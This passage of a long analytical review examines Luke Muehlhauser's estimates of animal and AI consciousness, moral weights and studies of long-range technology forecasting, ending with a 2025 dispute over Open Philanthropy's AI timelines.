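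| | Conscious as defined | Conscious in a way he would care about | Brain's similarity to a human's | Apparent sophistication of behaviour | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | >99% | >99% | n/a | Very high | 86 billion |
| Chimpanzees | 85% | 90% | High | High | about 28 billion |
| Cows | 75% | 80% | Moderate to high | Low | about 10 billion |
| Chickens | 70% | 80% | Low to moderate | Low | about 221 million |
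| Rainbow trout | 60% | 70% | Low | Low | about 12 million |
| Common fruit flies | 10% | 25% | Very low | Very low | 0.12 million |
| Gazami crabs | 7% | 20% | Very low | Very low | about 0.1 million |
| AlphaGo | <5% | <5% | None | None outside Go | n/a |

AlphaGo here means the version of DeepMind's Go-playing program that played the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Several of the neuron counts are guesses. Muehlhauser estimated the trout's by scaling a chicken's count by brain mass, and used a lobster's count for the crab.

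### Where the numbers came from

His probabilities for animals seemed to depend on four factors: how closely a species is related to humans, how similar its brain is, how sophisticated its behaviour looks, and how many neurons it has. Humans are the only clear case of consciousness, so he thought creatures that resemble them were more likely to be conscious. Sophisticated behaviour counted because human consciousness seems to go with abilities such as long-term planning, and because an animal with both simple and complex abilities meets the conditions of more of the competing theories of consciousness. A brain with more neurons probably performs more kinds of computation, some of which might be conscious.

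He first wrote down his intuitive probabilities, then asked himself what had influenced them and filled in the ratings, after which the probabilities shifted a little. The factors are therefore his best explanation of his intuitions rather than inputs to a calculation. They also overlap, since species more distantly related to humans usually have brains less similar to ours.

Muehlhauser found it hard to justify going above 95% for any other species, or below 5% for any animal with at least a hundred times as many neurons as *C. elegans*, a worm that has 302. In his public question session, he said he could argue for about a 10% chance that chimpanzees are not conscious. The argument was that simple learning from reward and punishment, with some biases supplied by evolution, might produce nearly all animal behaviour, and that consciousness might need a capacity for self-modelling that only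 humans have. He thought he could also argue for a 10% chance that Gazami crabs are conscious, partly because 100,000 neurons might be enough for a fairly sophisticated model of the self.

Muehlhauser says his probabilities fall gradually from species to species, with no sharp drop among animals that have a nervous system. His table doesn't quite support this, because the probability falls from 60% for trout to 10% for fruit flies, and he rated no animal in between, such as an octopus, that might show whether the decline is gradual.

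Muehlhauser's probabilities for consciousness he would care about are higher than those for consciousness in general because he suspected that the first category would turn out to be broader. On reflection, he might come to care about some processes that he then considered unconscious. The difference is small for cows, but the figures for flies and crabs more than double. He had also said that he might not care about a creature whose experiences were all neutral, which should lower the probabilities for consciousness he would care about. He guessed, though, that if fishes are conscious at all, they find at least some injuries unpleasant.

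Muehlhauser recorded his probabilities six times, and they hardly changed between July and October 2016. They rose a little in January 2017, when he studied the arguments for hidden qualia. If some apparently unconscious processing in the human brain is conscious, consciousness may be simpler than he had thought, and more animals are likely to have it.

The philosopher Ned Block makes one of these arguments. In an experiment he cites, people who briefly saw eight rectangles could identify the orientation of only four, yet they typically said they had seen all eight. Block concludes that people experience more than they can hold in memory and report. Other researchers have proposed different explanations for the results, and Muehlhauser gave the argument only some weight.

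The philosopher Derek Shiller argues that the human senses evolved to pick up only some of what is around us (people can't see ultraviolet light), so introspection probably misses some experiences too. The comparison makes it likely that introspection misses many brain processes, but the dispute is over whether any of those processes are experiences. Shiller also lists five kinds of hidden qualia and argues that at least one probably exists. If each kind had a 20% chance of existing and the five were independent, the chance of at least one would be 67%. But they are hardly independent, because a single correct theory of consciousness might rule out all five.

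### Acting on the numbers

Muehlhauser was "genuinely unsure" whether anyone should act on such probabilities. After training, he seemed well calibrated on trivia questions, meaning that about 70% of the answers he gave with 70% confidence were right. He had no such evidence that his judgments about consciousness were well calibrated, and as far as he knew, nobody else had it for theirs.

Muehlhauser published the numbers partly to make it easier for people to disagree with him, and partly because everyone who treats a fish differently from a rock already relies on some rough probability. He said he would bet, at 100-to-1 odds, that leading scientists polled in forty years would judge at least one species of fish to be conscious. But that bet only commits him to a probability above 1%, which is far below 60%.

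Open Philanthropy didn't need a precise probability that fish are conscious to decide whether to fund fish welfare. Muehlhauser recalled that his colleagues had been undecided about such grants before his investigation. He had hoped to find a good reason to draw a line somewhere in the animal kingdom, such as between animals with and without a cortex. He found none, so he could not say that chickens were much more likely to be conscious than fish. People also harm and kill far more fish than chickens, and some ways of helping fish looked cheap. Open Philanthropy began looking for fish welfare grants months before the report came out, and by June 2017 Lewis Bollard, who led its work on farm animals, had recommended more than $1 million in funding for them.

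Muehlhauser's moral views were only one factor in the decision. The people choosing the farm animal grants disagreed with many of them, and Open Philanthropy was willing to back projects that would probably fail, as long as the possible benefit was large. Muehlhauser warned that the decision might still prove unwise, because he had not yet studied how much a fish's interests should count.

A simple illustration shows how much depends on that question. Suppose the same money could help either 10,000 trout or 1,000 chickens, and would improve each animal's life equally by its own standards. With his figures of 70% for trout and 80% for chickens, the two options are equal when

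10,000 × 0.70 × (weight of a trout) = 1,000 × 0.80 × (weight of a chicken).

The money does more good for the trout if a trout's moral weight is more than about 0.11 of a chicken's. Using Muehlhauser's probabilities for consciousness as defined, 60% for the trout and 70% for the chicken, hardly changes this threshold. Halving the trout's probability would raise it only to 0.23, whereas moral weights could plausibly differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

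### Moral weight

Muehlhauser (2018) addressed this question in *Preliminary thoughts on moral weight*, a post he described as brainstorming rather than his settled view. He assumed that only the quality of experience from moment to moment matters, and asked how ten seconds of a trout's pain from an injury compares with ten seconds of a human's.

One possible difference is speed. A hummingbird reacts faster than a person, and if it has three times as many moments of experience per minute, a minute of its pleasure might count three times as much. Another is unity, or the degree to which experiences belong together in one mind. Dennett thinks animal experience is much less unified than human experience and gives most animals little moral weight for that reason. But a divided mind might also count for more, since someone might count a patient twice if the patient has two separate streams of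 consciousness.

The intensity of experience may matter most. Muehlhauser guessed that he would accept about ten seconds of the worst pain he had ever felt to avoid two months of the mildest discomfort. Two months is about five million seconds, so the worst pain would be roughly 500,000 times as bad per second. If one person's experiences can vary that much in intensity, the typical experiences of different species might too.

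He then gave ranges that someone with certain intuitions might reach. Each range is conditional on the animal being conscious and is meant to have an 80% chance of containing the right value.

| | Moral weight (human = 1) |
|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | 0.001 to 2 |
| Pigs | 0.0005 to 3.5 |
| Cows | 0.0001 to 5 |
| Chickens | 0.00005 to 10 |
| Rainbow trout | 0.00001 to 13 |
| Fruit flies | 0.000001 to 20 |

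The ranges widen in both directions as the animals get simpler. The low ends reflect the possibility that intensity falls steeply in simpler brains, and the high ends reflect the possibility that their experience is faster, less unified and perhaps more intense. In 2017 Muehlhauser suspected that insects and crabs would count for far less than mammals, but his later range for a fruit fly goes as high as 20.

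These ranges give some support to the fish grants. If the chicken's and the trout's weights are both at the bottom of their ranges, the trout counts for 0.2 times as much as the chicken. If both are at the top, it counts for 1.3 times as much. Both figures are above the 0.11 in the illustration. But the two weights may not vary together, and Muehlhauser offered the ranges only as examples.

The ranges are also too wide to average safely. Fitting a lognormal distribution to the range for chickens gives a median weight of about 0.02 but a mean of about 1,900. This distribution is a common choice for quantities that vary over many orders of magnitude. A funder that relied on the mean would value one chicken as much as about 1,900 people because of a tiny chance that chickens matter far more than people do.

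Muehlhauser warned of another problem with averaging, the two-envelope problem, in which the same beliefs give different answers depending on the unit. Suppose a chicken's experience is equally likely to count for 1% as much as a human's or just as much. If the unit is a human's experience, a chicken's is worth 0.505 on average. If the unit is a chicken's experience, a human's is worth either 100 or 1, which averages 50.5. That makes a chicken's experience worth only about 0.02 of a human's, roughly 1/25 of the first answer.

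*Welfare and moral weights*, a later collection of essays, proposes using the human as the unit of moral weight, because the ideas of welfare that people directly value come from human experience. This gives animals a higher priority. The choice makes sense for someone who starts from their own pain and asks how much of it a chicken feels, but it helps less with uncertainty between moral theories that share no common measure.

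Later estimates are narrower. *Moral weights for animals*, a set of personal notes, reports that the philosopher Bob Fischer puts a chicken's capacity for welfare at about a third of a human's. The notes' argument for this figure is that the pain system is very old in evolutionary terms, so there is little reason to expect a much weaker version in chickens. On that estimate, a trout would need a weight of only about 0.04 of a human's for the fish option in the illustration to break even. Fischer's figure falls within Muehlhauser's range for chickens, but that range is wide enough to include almost any estimate.

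### Programs as test cases

Nobody knows in detail which algorithms an animal's brain runs, so it is hard to say what anyone's moral intuitions about a trout are based on. Muehlhauser therefore examined his intuitions about computer programs, whose code he could read.

The simplest test program, a few lines long, creates a variable called `my_pain`, repeatedly adds 1 to it, and prints the current "pain level" each time. Muehlhauser felt no concern for it. Renaming the variable `my_pleasure` or `flibbertygibbets` changes only the printed words, so the name can't make the program suffer.

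Another program plays the video game Super Mario. Mario dodges bullets, jumps over pits, stomps on some enemies and avoids the ones with spikes. He seems to want to reach the end of the level. The program uses A* search, a standard method that compares possible routes by the steps taken so far and an estimate of the steps remaining. Muehlhauser thought that anyone who studied the algorithm would conclude that it has no experience.

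He then took a puzzle game, *MESH: Hero*, for which he had once written extra code, and imagined giving its main character more abilities:

- The hero plans its own route to the exit.
- It knows only about objects in its line of sight and explores to find the rest.
- It moves smoothly and detects when another object touches its "skin".
- One in a hundred of its skin pixels becomes a damage sensor, and a touch there makes it pull away.
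- It has a health score that starts at 1,000 and falls with each injury.
- The sensors send signals to a "brain", which triggers the reflex.

He did not think the hero was conscious at any stage. Yet by the end it seemed to meet several of the criteria that the biologist Victoria Braithwaite had used to argue that fishes are conscious, including damage sensors, signals to a brain, and a rudimentary model of itself. He expected Braithwaite to agree that the hero was not conscious, in which case she must have meant something more demanding than the wording of her criteria suggests.

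The same problem affects words such as "goal" and "desire". Carruthers holds that a being can suffer moral harm when it believes its desires have been frustrated, even if it has no conscious experience. Programmers can give the hero the goal of reaching the exit and have it record that a wall is in the way. Muehlhauser guessed that Carruthers would not count this as harm, and asked what would have to be added to the program before Carruthers would. Anyone who says that a fish or an AI system matters because it has goals needs to answer a similar question.

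A biologist could reply that words like "goal" are shorthand for much richer abilities in a real animal, so a toy program built to fit the words shows little about fishes. Muehlhauser accepted that his sketch did not refute Braithwaite, whose full account includes details the hero lacks. The exercise is a good test of definitions but weaker evidence about consciousness, because Muehlhauser judged each version of the hero only by intuition.

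Carruthers also invented a character called Phenumb, who is conscious and pursues projects but feels nothing when they succeed or fail. Carruthers finds it obvious that Phenumb deserves moral concern. Muehlhauser agreed at first, but later leaned towards thinking that Phenumb is not a moral patient if none of his experiences feel good or bad. He compared Phenumb with people who have auto-activation deficit, a rare result of brain damage. One patient spent many days doing nothing without getting bored, and described "a blank in my mind". From the case reports, Muehlhauser thought a patient like this could probably explain a good chess move without feeling any pleasure in it. If Muehlhauser is right about Phenumb, having goals is not enough to show that an AI system matters morally.

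Muehlhauser wanted to take the exercise further with working code. *A Software Agent Illustrating Some Features of an Illusionist Account of Consciousness* (Muehlhauser 2017) describes a small program by Buck Shlegeris that imitates some of the puzzling things people believe about their own experience. The program stores each colour as a number from 0 to 255, but the part that answers questions has access only to the differences between colours. The program can tell whether the first colour was closer to the second or the third, but when asked whether the fourth colour was number 20, it answers that it doesn't know.

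As a result, the program concludes that each colour has a definite quality that it cannot put into words, much as people do about red. It also concludes that another agent might see all the colours swapped round, and that it cannot be wrong about its own experiences. The last conclusion draws on a suggestion by the philosopher François Kammerer that people think of having an illusion as being affected exactly as they would be by the real thing. Searle had appealed to the same belief when he rejected illusionism.

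Muehlhauser did not think the program was close to being a moral patient. Its belief about colours is the most informative result, because it follows from a limit on what information one part of the program can get from another, and human brains may have similar limits. The belief that it cannot be mistaken is less impressive, since Shlegeris had to supply the assumptions behind it. Even if a program reaches the same conclusion as a person, that does not show that the person reached it the same way.

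Open Philanthropy did not continue the project, though it was willing to consider funding a suitable team. Much of the code only ran the theorem prover, the software that did the reasoning. Muehlhauser had hoped that about one in five attempts to program a proposed mechanism would reveal something interesting about it, but he lowered that estimate. He also realised that an explanation of ten such mechanisms would be so long that hardly anyone would read it.

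### Self-report and language models

Muehlhauser thought the best available evidence about consciousness was what people say about their experiences. He thought almost any behaviour might occur without consciousness, but allowed that describing one's experiences as humans do might be an exception, at least for systems of a reasonable size.

Language models have made that exception much harder to defend. They learn to predict human writing, which is full of descriptions of pain, colour and fear, so they can produce such descriptions whether or not they feel anything. The essay *Thoughts on AGI consciousness / sentience* argues that models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 describe consciousness for very different reasons than people do, so their words are essentially no evidence of whether they are conscious. The argument applies equally to models that claim to be conscious and models that deny it.

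Muehlhauser's robot test for theories of consciousness already allowed for this. The test depends on why the robot says it is conscious, which researchers can't learn from a transcript. They would have to look inside the model, and they would need some idea of what to look for.

One approach is to check whether an AI system has features drawn from several theories of consciousness, such as a workspace that shares information across the whole system. This avoids relying on what the system says about itself. But Muehlhauser found the theories unconvincing, and his example of a puzzle-game hero shows how easily a trivial program can match a loosely worded feature. Such a checklist is only useful if it specifies the mechanism in enough detail to exclude the hero.

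His figure of less than 5% for AlphaGo does not apply to current systems. He gave it partly because AlphaGo could do only one thing and partly because he could largely trace how it worked. Language models have a wide range of abilities, and nobody can fully trace how they produce an answer. He had said he would begin to worry about the game's hero if a large learning system controlled the character and he could no longer follow what the system was doing. That worry is a reason to investigate, but it comes from not understanding the system and is not a sign of consciousness. His two factors based on kinship and brain anatomy are little help in judging software, which shares no ancestors with humans.

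*no ghost in the machine*, an essay that shares Muehlhauser's illusionism, treats consciousness as an ordinary scientific problem, like explaining life, with no mystery left once its mechanisms are understood. It rejects the picture of consciousness behind some people's fear that an AI system might appear content, or not conscious at all, while suffering in a way no outsider could ever discover. If the essay is right, careful study of a system could in principle reveal everything about its experience, but people would still have to decide which of the processes they found deserve moral concern.

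## Studies of long-range forecasting and their use in the funder's AI work

Muehlhauser had no way to check his probabilities for fish. Old technology forecasts are easier to judge because their dates have passed and someone can look up what happened. A funder also has a practical reason to check them, since a grant meant to produce results in twenty years depends on a guess about the world at that time.

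### One famous book and eight young fields

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright had a panel rate the list. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016), Muehlhauser thought Albright's method reasonable enough that he did not rescore the forecasts.

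Eight experts independently rated each forecast on a scale from 1, for a truly remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for "What were they thinking?" About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate. Forecasts about direct satellite broadcasting and the business use of computers were rated best, while those about human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst.

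The cut-off is harsh enough that one judge could make a forecast fail. A rating of 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, and a 3 meant that it had not happened yet. A forecast that got a 2 from seven judges and a 3 from the eighth averaged 2.125 and failed. Most of the panel may therefore have thought that some of the failed forecasts were right.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that someone responsible could argue "a great likelihood" of success for each innovation, and that they would probably agree in 90 to 95% of cases. Muehlhauser took this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations to come true. His evidence was a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Those are odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%, so everything on the main list should have been above 83%.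 He concluded that they were hugely overconfident.

A more generous reading weakens this conclusion but doesn't reverse it. If they agreed with only 90 of the forecasts and gave each an 83% chance, they should have expected about 75 to come true. Muehlhauser also considered that "a great likelihood" might mean as little as 65%. In that case they should have expected about 59, and the harsh cut-off could explain much of the remaining gap. It is harder to judge whether 45% is a good score, because nobody polled other experts on the list in 1967 to find out how obvious the forecasts looked.

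Muehlhauser's other historical study, *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), examined what grants can achieve over decades by looking at how philanthropists had helped new fields grow. He chose cases partly for their resemblance to the small field of AI risk research in mid-2016 and partly because helpful histories existed. His announcement, *New Report on Early Field Growth* (2017), lists eight: four scientific or medical fields (bioethics, American geriatrics, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology) and four movements (neoliberalism, animal advocacy, American environmentalism and the conservative legal movement). He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and skimmed histories of the others.

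Bioethics grew because American doctors neglected medical ethics. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in it. The Rockefeller and Kennedy foundations, among others, paid for research centres, so when courts and government commissions wanted experts, bioethicists were available. By 1984, 84% of schools required a course. Muehlhauser estimated that $10 million to $20 million of such funding from the late 1960s through the 1970s probably played a major role in transforming the field, though he noted that people still argue about whether the change was good.

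The funders of the conservative legal movement succeeded after changing their strategy. In a 1980 report, Michael Horowitz told them that their regional law firms were too close to local businesses, and that they should compete in universities and think long term. Neoliberalism also succeeded through decades of investment in academics, but its ideas benefited large companies and wealthy people, who could pay to spread them. Muehlhauser doubted that the same approach would work as well for a cause without such natural backers.

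Cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) and molecular nanotechnology (the proposed use of tiny machines to build things atom by atom) hardly grew. Their advocates sought popular attention before doing much technical work, and they disparaged scientists in neighbouring fields, who then shut them out. Muehlhauser was very uncertain whether this limited the fields' growth. Both fields may have stayed small simply because their central claims were doubtful.

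His main conclusion was that funders have already tried most of the obvious methods, such as paying for workshops, fellowships and professorships, and that these methods often work. The word "often" is hard to support from this sample, because he chose his cases partly by which histories were available, and there are few histories of fields that received money and then disappeared.

### Seven obstacles

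Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to get beyond a single book. He searched for studies that had scored large collections of long-range forecasts, meaning forecasts about events ten or more years ahead. He found a few, including Albright's, but all had serious limitations. He collected other old forecasting exercises and decided that scoring them himself would take more effort than the results were worth. He then commissioned a new study from researchers whose earlier work had been unusually transparent, and found its results hard to learn from too. He gave seven reasons why the past record teaches so little:

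- Many forecasts are too vague to judge.
- Even when a forecast is precise, the data needed to check it may not exist.
- Forecasters rarely state how confident they are in numbers.
- There is usually no simple baseline to compare the forecasts with.
- Forecasters often had little incentive to be accurate. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with the best-known exercises ever went back to check them.
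- Very few studies can show why some forecasts did better than others, for example by assigning methods at random.
- The forecasts may differ too much from the ones a grantmaker needs.

Two forecasts from the commissioned study illustrate the first obstacle. One, from 1972, was that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. Anyone can check this against measurements, which put the level that year at about 370. The other, from 1964, was that by 2000 automation would have advanced from "many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asked whether a machine would count if it did well only on IQ tests, or if it could beat people at chess. The forecast had come true by 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, if chess is enough, but it was wrong if the machine also needs common sense.

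Missing probabilities are just as damaging, because without them a cautious forecaster and an overconfident one can have identical records. Suppose two forecasters are each right half the time, but one gave every forecast a 50% chance and the other 90%. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. The cautious forecaster scores 0.25 and the overconfident one 0.41.

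A baseline is necessary because some questions are easier than others. Kahn and Wiener's 45% accuracy would be poor if each forecast had been a choice between two equally likely outcomes, because random guessing would have got 50% right. It would be respectable with three such outcomes, since guessing would then have got only 33%. But a forecast of human hibernation has no obvious set of equally likely alternatives, so its accuracy can't be compared with random guessing in this way.

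The psychologist Philip Tetlock designed his questions to avoid this problem. For example, in his Expert Political Judgment project, he asked experts whether defence would take a larger, smaller or similar share of a country's spending in ten years. He could compare their answers with random choice. The questions looked 1 to 25 years ahead, but when he published his results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due. His "long-term" results mostly cover three to five years.

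Muehlhauser found that accuracy in those results had declined towards chance by less than he had assumed when he first heard about them. People sometimes cite them as proof that expert forecasts are no better than chance after five years. The data are not enough to determine how accurate forecasts are at ten years or more. Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project is even less help, because most of its forecasts were for one to six months ahead. Tetlock and colleagues published further evidence on the first project's long-range forecasts in 2023.

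It is also unclear how closely Tetlock's experts resemble a grantmaker's staff. Many people at Open Philanthropy had done calibration training and knew Tetlock's findings, which should help. But they usually wrote their questions quickly and imprecisely while filling in a grant form, and often about events with no useful track record. Muehlhauser concluded that the funder should keep making numerical long-range forecasts so that it could eventually learn from its own record.

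### The commissioned study

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents that Open Philanthropy had chosen, including *The Year 2000* and several United Nations reports. Her team at Bryce Space and Technology established the outcome of 435. If a forecast named a single year, the team counted it as a success when the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length, so a ten-year forecast could be three years early or late. By this standard, 152 of the 435 forecasts succeeded, or 35%.

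| Method | Successes | Forecasts checked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating numerical trends | 38 | 80 | 48% |
| Judging trends without numbers | 15 | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 41 | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 40 | 133 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 10 | 61 | 16% |

(The table omits two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.)

Of the 61 forecasts in the last row, 60 came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation report, the same one that contained the prediction of high-IQ machines. The low score could reflect the method, the year, the questions or that particular group of experts, so it may not be a good guide to the reliability of AI timelines, which depend heavily on surveys of experts.

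Mullins also concluded that every method did better than uninformed guessing, for which she calculated a success rate of 21%. Her test doesn't support this conclusion, because it assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing and looked for strong evidence against that assumption. The expert forecasts had a success rate of 17% after she removed outliers, which was too close to 21% to show that they were worse than guessing, but doesn't suggest that they were better. The other four methods in the table did beat 21% by a clear margin. However, Muehlhauser did not find her model of random guessing convincing.

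She also found that forecasts succeeded about as often whether they looked ten years ahead (34%) or more than twenty (36%). The margin explains at least part of this, because it grows with the length of the forecast. The carbon dioxide forecast looked 28 years ahead, so its margin was more than eight years. The level reached 380 parts per million in about 2005, so the forecast would count as a success even though it was wrong about 2000.

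### Evidence since 2019

Karnofsky made another attempt with the research group Arb Research. He wanted people who had thought about future technology but were not famous for being right, and chose the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions and scored hundreds of them. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, reports these results for predictions at least thirty years ahead:

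| | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Correct, ignoring ambiguous | Correct among difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

Karnofsky thought Asimov impressive, Clarke fairly solid and Heinlein bad. He read Albright's results in the same way, as showing that people often get 40 to 50% of their interesting predictions right but present them with too much confidence. The distinction is useful because an overconfident forecaster may still know something. But the scores have the weaknesses Muehlhauser had listed. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually filled in the author's average, and the scorers judged difficulty decades later. Karnofsky also had a stake in the answer, because he was defending his argument that AI could make this the most important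 century in history.

His post contains better evidence on whether longer-range forecasts are less accurate. In 1999 Kurzweil made predictions for both 2009 and 2019. Later assessors rated about as many of the 2009 predictions true as false, but they rated almost three times as many of the 2019 predictions false as true. A difference in skill can't explain the decline, since Kurzweil made both sets in the same year, though the later predictions may also have been bolder.

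In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. The project avoided most of the obstacles Muehlhauser had identified by using checkable questions, stated probabilities, a baseline and prize money. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. About 70% of the combined forecasts did better than spreading probability evenly over the possible range. On a logarithmic score, where an even spread earns zero, they averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all the site's numerical questions.

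Prieto found no overall bias towards faster or slower progress, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks, the standard tests of its abilities, and overestimated growth in computing power and research papers. Prieto doubted that all these measures were relevant. The computing power measure mostly tracked supercomputers that run scientific simulations, and some of the fastest had none of the chips used for AI. He found no strong evidence that longer-range forecasts were less accurate, but he was comparing forecasts of less than a year with forecasts of about two years. The tournament is an example of how to score forecasts properly, but its forecasts were too short-range to test whether anyone can predict events ten years ahead.

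Open Philanthropy also scored its staff's predictions about grants. *Open Philanthropy*, a page of extracts from the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes their calibration as great and their accuracy as better than chance but not very impressive. Forecasters can be well calibrated without being very accurate. For example, someone who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads is perfectly calibrated but can't predict the next toss better than chance.

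### What Karnofsky took from the studies

Muehlhauser wrote his review of past AI forecasts to inform Open Philanthropy's investigation of AI risk. Karnofsky cited that review and the timelines study in May 2016. He repeated the timelines study's finding that the best available survey implied at least a 10% chance of human-level machines within twenty years, and he noted that computers might already match the brain's processing power. He thought such evidence gave "relatively little to go on" and put much more weight on other arguments.

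Karnofsky concluded from the review that researchers had been too optimistic in at least one period, but he saw little sign of the same problem since the 1970s, and therefore little extra reason to discount current forecasts. He was less sure than Muehlhauser that careful study would have protected the funder in the 1960s, and thought there was a substantial chance that the funder would have believed the early optimists.

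Karnofsky was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support his estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%. He based the estimate mainly on long conversations with three AI researchers who were also close friends: Dario Amodei (now chief executive of Anthropic), Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They worked with three others on a list of the main problems AI had yet to solve. None of the problems clearly needed decades of trial and error, and the list was not obviously long. Karnofsky admitted that the group was not representative of the field.

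The documented influence of Muehlhauser's two studies is therefore modest. They supported a view that Karnofsky held mainly for other reasons, and helped him answer an objection to it. They might have mattered more if their findings had been different. Karnofsky wrote that he would have thought about the issue "quite differently" if the surveys had produced much later dates.

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky announced that AI would get more senior staff time that year than any other cause. He called a twenty-year horizon urgent because philanthropy often takes a long time to produce results. He planned to look for past cases in which philanthropists had helped technical fields grow, and Muehlhauser then did this in his case studies. Muehlhauser wrote that AI risk was the area where the funder was most likely to apply the lessons of these studies soon.

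Crediting the case studies with particular AI grants is guesswork. For example, their warning about cryonics resembles Karnofsky's concern that publicity about AI risk could make AI researchers hostile, but he had published that concern the year before. The forecasting study and the Metaculus tournament both date from 2019, but the idea that the study led to the tournament is also a guess.

### The dispute over the funder's timelines

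By 2020 the funder's researchers were building detailed models of AI timelines. In the best known, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative system and when someone would be able to afford it. Her method was a more elaborate version of one that Muehlhauser had given very little weight in 2016. She used several biological comparisons, from the computation in one human lifetime to that in all of evolution, and her starting estimates ranged from about 10^28 to 10^41 operations. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three and a half years, up to a limit. Her median date for a transformative system was 2050.

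Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, attacked this work in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky 2025), posted on the forum LessWrong on 20 December 2025. He argued that Open Philanthropy had placed advanced AI too far in the future and underestimated its danger, and that these beliefs "were in control of funding". His other main example was a report by Joe Carlsmith that put the risk of catastrophe at about 5%. He asked for evidence that anyone who expected AI within thirty years, or gave ruin more than a 10% chance, had controlled substantial money before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

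Some replies accepted his description of the beliefs. One researcher, who had worked at a centre that Open Philanthropy funded, agreed that in about 2020 the organisation's view was roughly a thirty-year median and a 10% chance of ruin. But he thought this made little difference to grants for technical research, because people usually prefer to prepare for cases where AI arrives soon. He also recalled a member of the funder's staff refusing to tell him their opinion, so that grantees would not adapt their work to it.

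In another reply, a commenter cited Karnofsky's 2016 statement that the 10% chance within twenty years was important to the priority he gave AI. The commenter argued that the funder would have made very different grants if it had simply assumed that AI was more than thirty years away.

The person who oversaw the funder's AI risk work from 2016 to 2022, evidently Karnofsky, also answered. In 2021 he had put the chance of transformative AI at 50% by 2060 and at least 10% by 2036. He now put it at more than 50% by about 2031, and accepted that his earlier timelines might count as bad. But he said he had spent significant time asking what the funder should do if it had only ten, five or three years. In his view, many people with the shortest timelines had wanted less policy work and faster spending, which would often have been worse.

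Yudkowsky was not satisfied, and said that when a funder tells researchers the danger is probably distant and survivable, it gets papers that do more harm than good, because researchers know what their funder wants to hear. Other commenters questioned his record. In 2017 he had made an even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by 2030, although he said at the time that the bet was not very serious. One commenter calculated that Yudkowsky's implied forecast would prove better than Cotra's only if an AI able to kill everyone and run the economy arrived before 2037.

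Yudkowsky's criticism of the forecasts is better supported than his criticism of the grants. Karnofsky's own estimate has moved decades earlier. But the 2016 posts show that the funder acted on a less-than-even chance of early AI, so its median date was not all that mattered. The posts also give Yudkowsky some support, because if a 10% chance was enough to raise AI's priority, a 40% chance might have raised it further. The replies about how staff chose grants are mostly recollections from people who worked for the funder or received its money. Nobody in the discussion offered a breakdown of grants by assumed timeline, which would be better evidence.

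### Muehlhauser's later role

Muehlhauser moved from advising on grants to making them, and ran the funder's work on US AI policy as part of a team called AI Governance & Policy. According to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), Watney, who had co-founded the think tank Institute for Progress, took over the US portfolio in July 2026. Muehlhauser, who had helped recruit him for this purpose, renamed his own team AI Governance & International Policy. The team may still make some US grants, but Coefficient Giving hopes Watney will eventually be responsible for all of them.
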